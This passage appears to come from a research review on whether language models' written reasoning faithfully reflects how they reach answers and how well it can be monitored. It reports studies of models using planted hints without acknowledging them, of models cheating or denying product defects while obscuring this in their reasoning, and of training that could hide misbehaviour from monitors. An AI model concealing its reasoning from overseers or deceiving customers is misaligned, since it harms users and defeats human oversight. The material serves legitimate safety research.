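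| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Altered steps misled Gemma and Llama more often on harder tasks. The kind of alteration can't explain this, because changing numbers misled Gemma on 64.5% of attempts at BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems but on 3.9% at GSM8K. These models depended least on their written steps on GSM8K, which is a problem for step labels because that is also where DeepMind's annotators agreed so well on the first error.

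But a model that ignores an altered step isn't necessarily reasoning unfaithfully. In the example, it may have gone back to the question and added 5 and 3, as a careful person would. Jia and Mu accept that their test measures only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

Two people independently labelled 500 of the continuations and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.93), with no disagreements about whether the model had followed the error. They also found that the automatic labels had wrongly marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as incorrect. In a random sample, people found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. This rate is still higher than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%), but the difference between easy and hard tasks is smaller than in the table.

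Another weakness of altering text is that the model then reads a transcript that no longer fits the question. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) left the text alone and changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. Their questions required following two to six links through a list of facts about made-up names. For each step, they ran a second version of the question in which that step led to a different name, then copied the activations at that step into the original run. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to the one that the different name implied.

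Copying the activations for the written steps changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 76.9% of cases, while editing the text of the same steps changed it in 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. That may be so, but part of the gap probably comes from the limits of copying, since copying the activations for the underlying fact in the question changed the answer only 83% of the time.

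A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps less as the questions got longer, with the rate falling from 68% at two links to 30% at six. Jia and Mu found the opposite, but on very different tasks. Harder problems may increase a model's need for its steps while also making a weak model worse at using them.

A step's effect on the answer also depends on where it comes in the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely reasoning models were to give each possible answer as they wrote. The models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. An annotator who labels every step would spend a lot of time on steps written after the model had settled on its answer.

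Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, ran a stricter test on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They looked for passages that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 41.9% of the model's solutions to graduate-level science questions contained such a passage. The reasoning in the other solutions may still have affected the answer, since many small shifts could add up without any of them passing the threshold.

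### Planting a hint

A model can also use information that it never mentions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open reasoning models for this on 498 multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers B. Young asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the hint has presumably influenced it. The reasoning counts as faithful if it acknowledges the professor's opinion as a reason, rather than presenting only other arguments for C.

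Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) had tested two models with the same six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young's figures are much higher, at 69.7% overall and between 39.7% and 89.9% for individual models, though model size made little difference. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

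DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests as explanations that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new definition of acknowledgement was broader. The definition matters. Young classified the same 10,276 cases using two methods. One searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, and the other had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

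| Hint | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by one method and seventh by the other. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports an overall rate of 74.4% when searching for phrases alone. Young didn't have people label the cases, so there is no human standard for judging which figure is closest. A mention of the professor followed by an independent argument could reasonably count either way.

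Which text the overseer sees also matters. In a similar set of cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. Another 11.8% mentioned it in neither.

Young's hints all point to wrong answers, so the argument for C should contain a mistake that an annotator labeling the steps could find, although the annotator wouldn't learn what caused it. A hint that points to the right answer is harder to detect, because every step may be correct. According to work by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

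Unfaithful reasoning sometimes leaves a visible error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions written without a planted hint. People confirmed clearly illogical shortcuts in 13 of 69 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model graded its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a step in all 13, which the paper takes as a sign that strong models are aware of such errors. This is weak evidence of awareness, because the model also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56.

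### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether decomposition makes reasoning more faithful. They compared three ways for a 2023 Anthropic model to answer 1,200 questions, some from HotpotQA and StrategyQA. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

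For example, one question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. One copy of the model is asked just the year The Shins formed (1996), and a separate copy is asked just the year Paramore formed (2004). The model then receives both answers along with the original question.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
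| Correct answers | **86.0%** | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | **33.6%** |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | **20.5** |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | **9.2 points** |

Factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, gave the most faithful reasoning on all three tests, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model got 79.7% right when it saw worked examples and answered directly, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gained by reasoning step by step.

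Comparing the two decomposition methods also helps show where the gain comes from. Writing sub-questions alone made the answer depend much more on the text when a step was wrong, but it didn't protect the model from the user's suggestion and may have made it more susceptible. Only separate contexts protected it, partly by design, since a copy of the model that is asked when a band formed is never shown the user's belief. The suggestion can still affect the choice of sub-questions and the final answer, which may be why some of the loss remained.

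Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and Ought's judges had the same problem of missing context. The model wrote the sub-questions, guided by 14 examples that the researchers had refined by hand, so the experiment is stronger evidence for decomposition in general than for large collections of human decompositions.

Later models also seem to lose accuracy when they answer sub-questions separately. GPT-5.1 did worse this way in Madhwal and colleagues' tests, though they didn't measure faithfulness. A reasoning model may also write a long chain of thought for each sub-question, and that text can be unfaithful too. An overseer would then have smaller pieces to check, which helps, but would have the same doubt about each one.

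### Should developers reward good steps?

Step labels don't affect what a model writes if developers use them only to train a verifier that chooses among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did. If developers use the verifier's scores as rewards, the model may learn to reason in sound steps that people can follow, which would make it easier to oversee. It may also learn to write steps that look sound while something else determines the answer. The labels don't show which has happened, because they describe only the text.

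Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain that rewarding approved reasoning steps could remove evidence of misbehaviour without changing the behaviour. If a model is rewarded only for its final answers, nothing directly penalises what it writes before them. Its reasoning may therefore reveal things it has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat, and models have often described their misbehaviour in their reasoning.

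But Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could lead models to reason more safely and make it possible to supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, which was also Ought's argument in 2022. They would accept a small loss of monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) in return for a large improvement in how models behave.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, but Anthropic's 2025 study found a modest improvement that soon levelled off. Anwar and colleagues add that recent leading models can do more without writing out their reasoning. If fewer tasks require written steps, overseers will depend more on the model's tendency to write them anyway, which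 training can strengthen or weaken.

OpenAI, which paid for PRM800K, has since argued against training a model's chain of thought directly. In a 2024 statement quoted in *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, the company said it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or users' preferences if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* repeats that reading a model's reasoning works only without such training.

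Following this policy takes some care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' reasoning to the system that computes their rewards. One affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the person checking knew to look for it, a check of 100 random episodes would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing an error that common. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic check, similar to the altered-step test, in which only the reasoning is changed to see whether the reward changes. It is unclear how much the errors affected the models, and one of the post's contributors doubts that they are the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

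### Rewarding the connection between steps and answers

Developers could also reward faithfulness, but this can make measures of it less reliable. *CRoS* (2026) found that models rewarded whenever removing part of their reasoning changed the answer learned to write less informative reasoning, presumably because an answer that is partly a guess changes easily. Only 27% of the reasoning from one such method and 30% from another explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for the paper's own method. Rewarding models for changing their answer after a mistake was inserted into their reasoning made them explore and correct themselves less.

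*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that checking every claim in a model's reasoning gave inconsistent results, possibly because the evaluator treated tentative ideas as final claims. The researchers instead had the model summarise its reasoning and checked the summary. This avoids penalising a model for considering a wrong idea, but a summary is one step further from whatever produced the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses judgements of the reasoning more sparingly, to filter out training attempts in which the quality of the reasoning doesn't match the final result.

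Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for how much it tells a reader about the output, whether or not anyone approves of it. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's reward is:

reward = [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | reasoning from each attempt))] / length of output

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.25, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the output is equally likely after any of the reasoning, the reward is zero.

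They tried this on a model that had learned in earlier training to deny product defects to customers and to obscure this in its reasoning. Afterwards, it denied defects in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. On a programming task, a model with similar earlier training also cheated much less afterwards, but the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating.

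The gains are less clear for models with undamaged reasoning. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's science solutions with at least one influential passage rose from 41.9% to between 43.4% and 45.5%, well within the margin of error. Some of the other evidence comes from a language model's ratings of how readable and complete the reasoning was, two measures that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed. Those ratings share the main limitation of human step labels, since reasoning can be readable and complete without having produced the answer. Anwar and colleagues also say more work is needed to establish whether the gains survive continued training.
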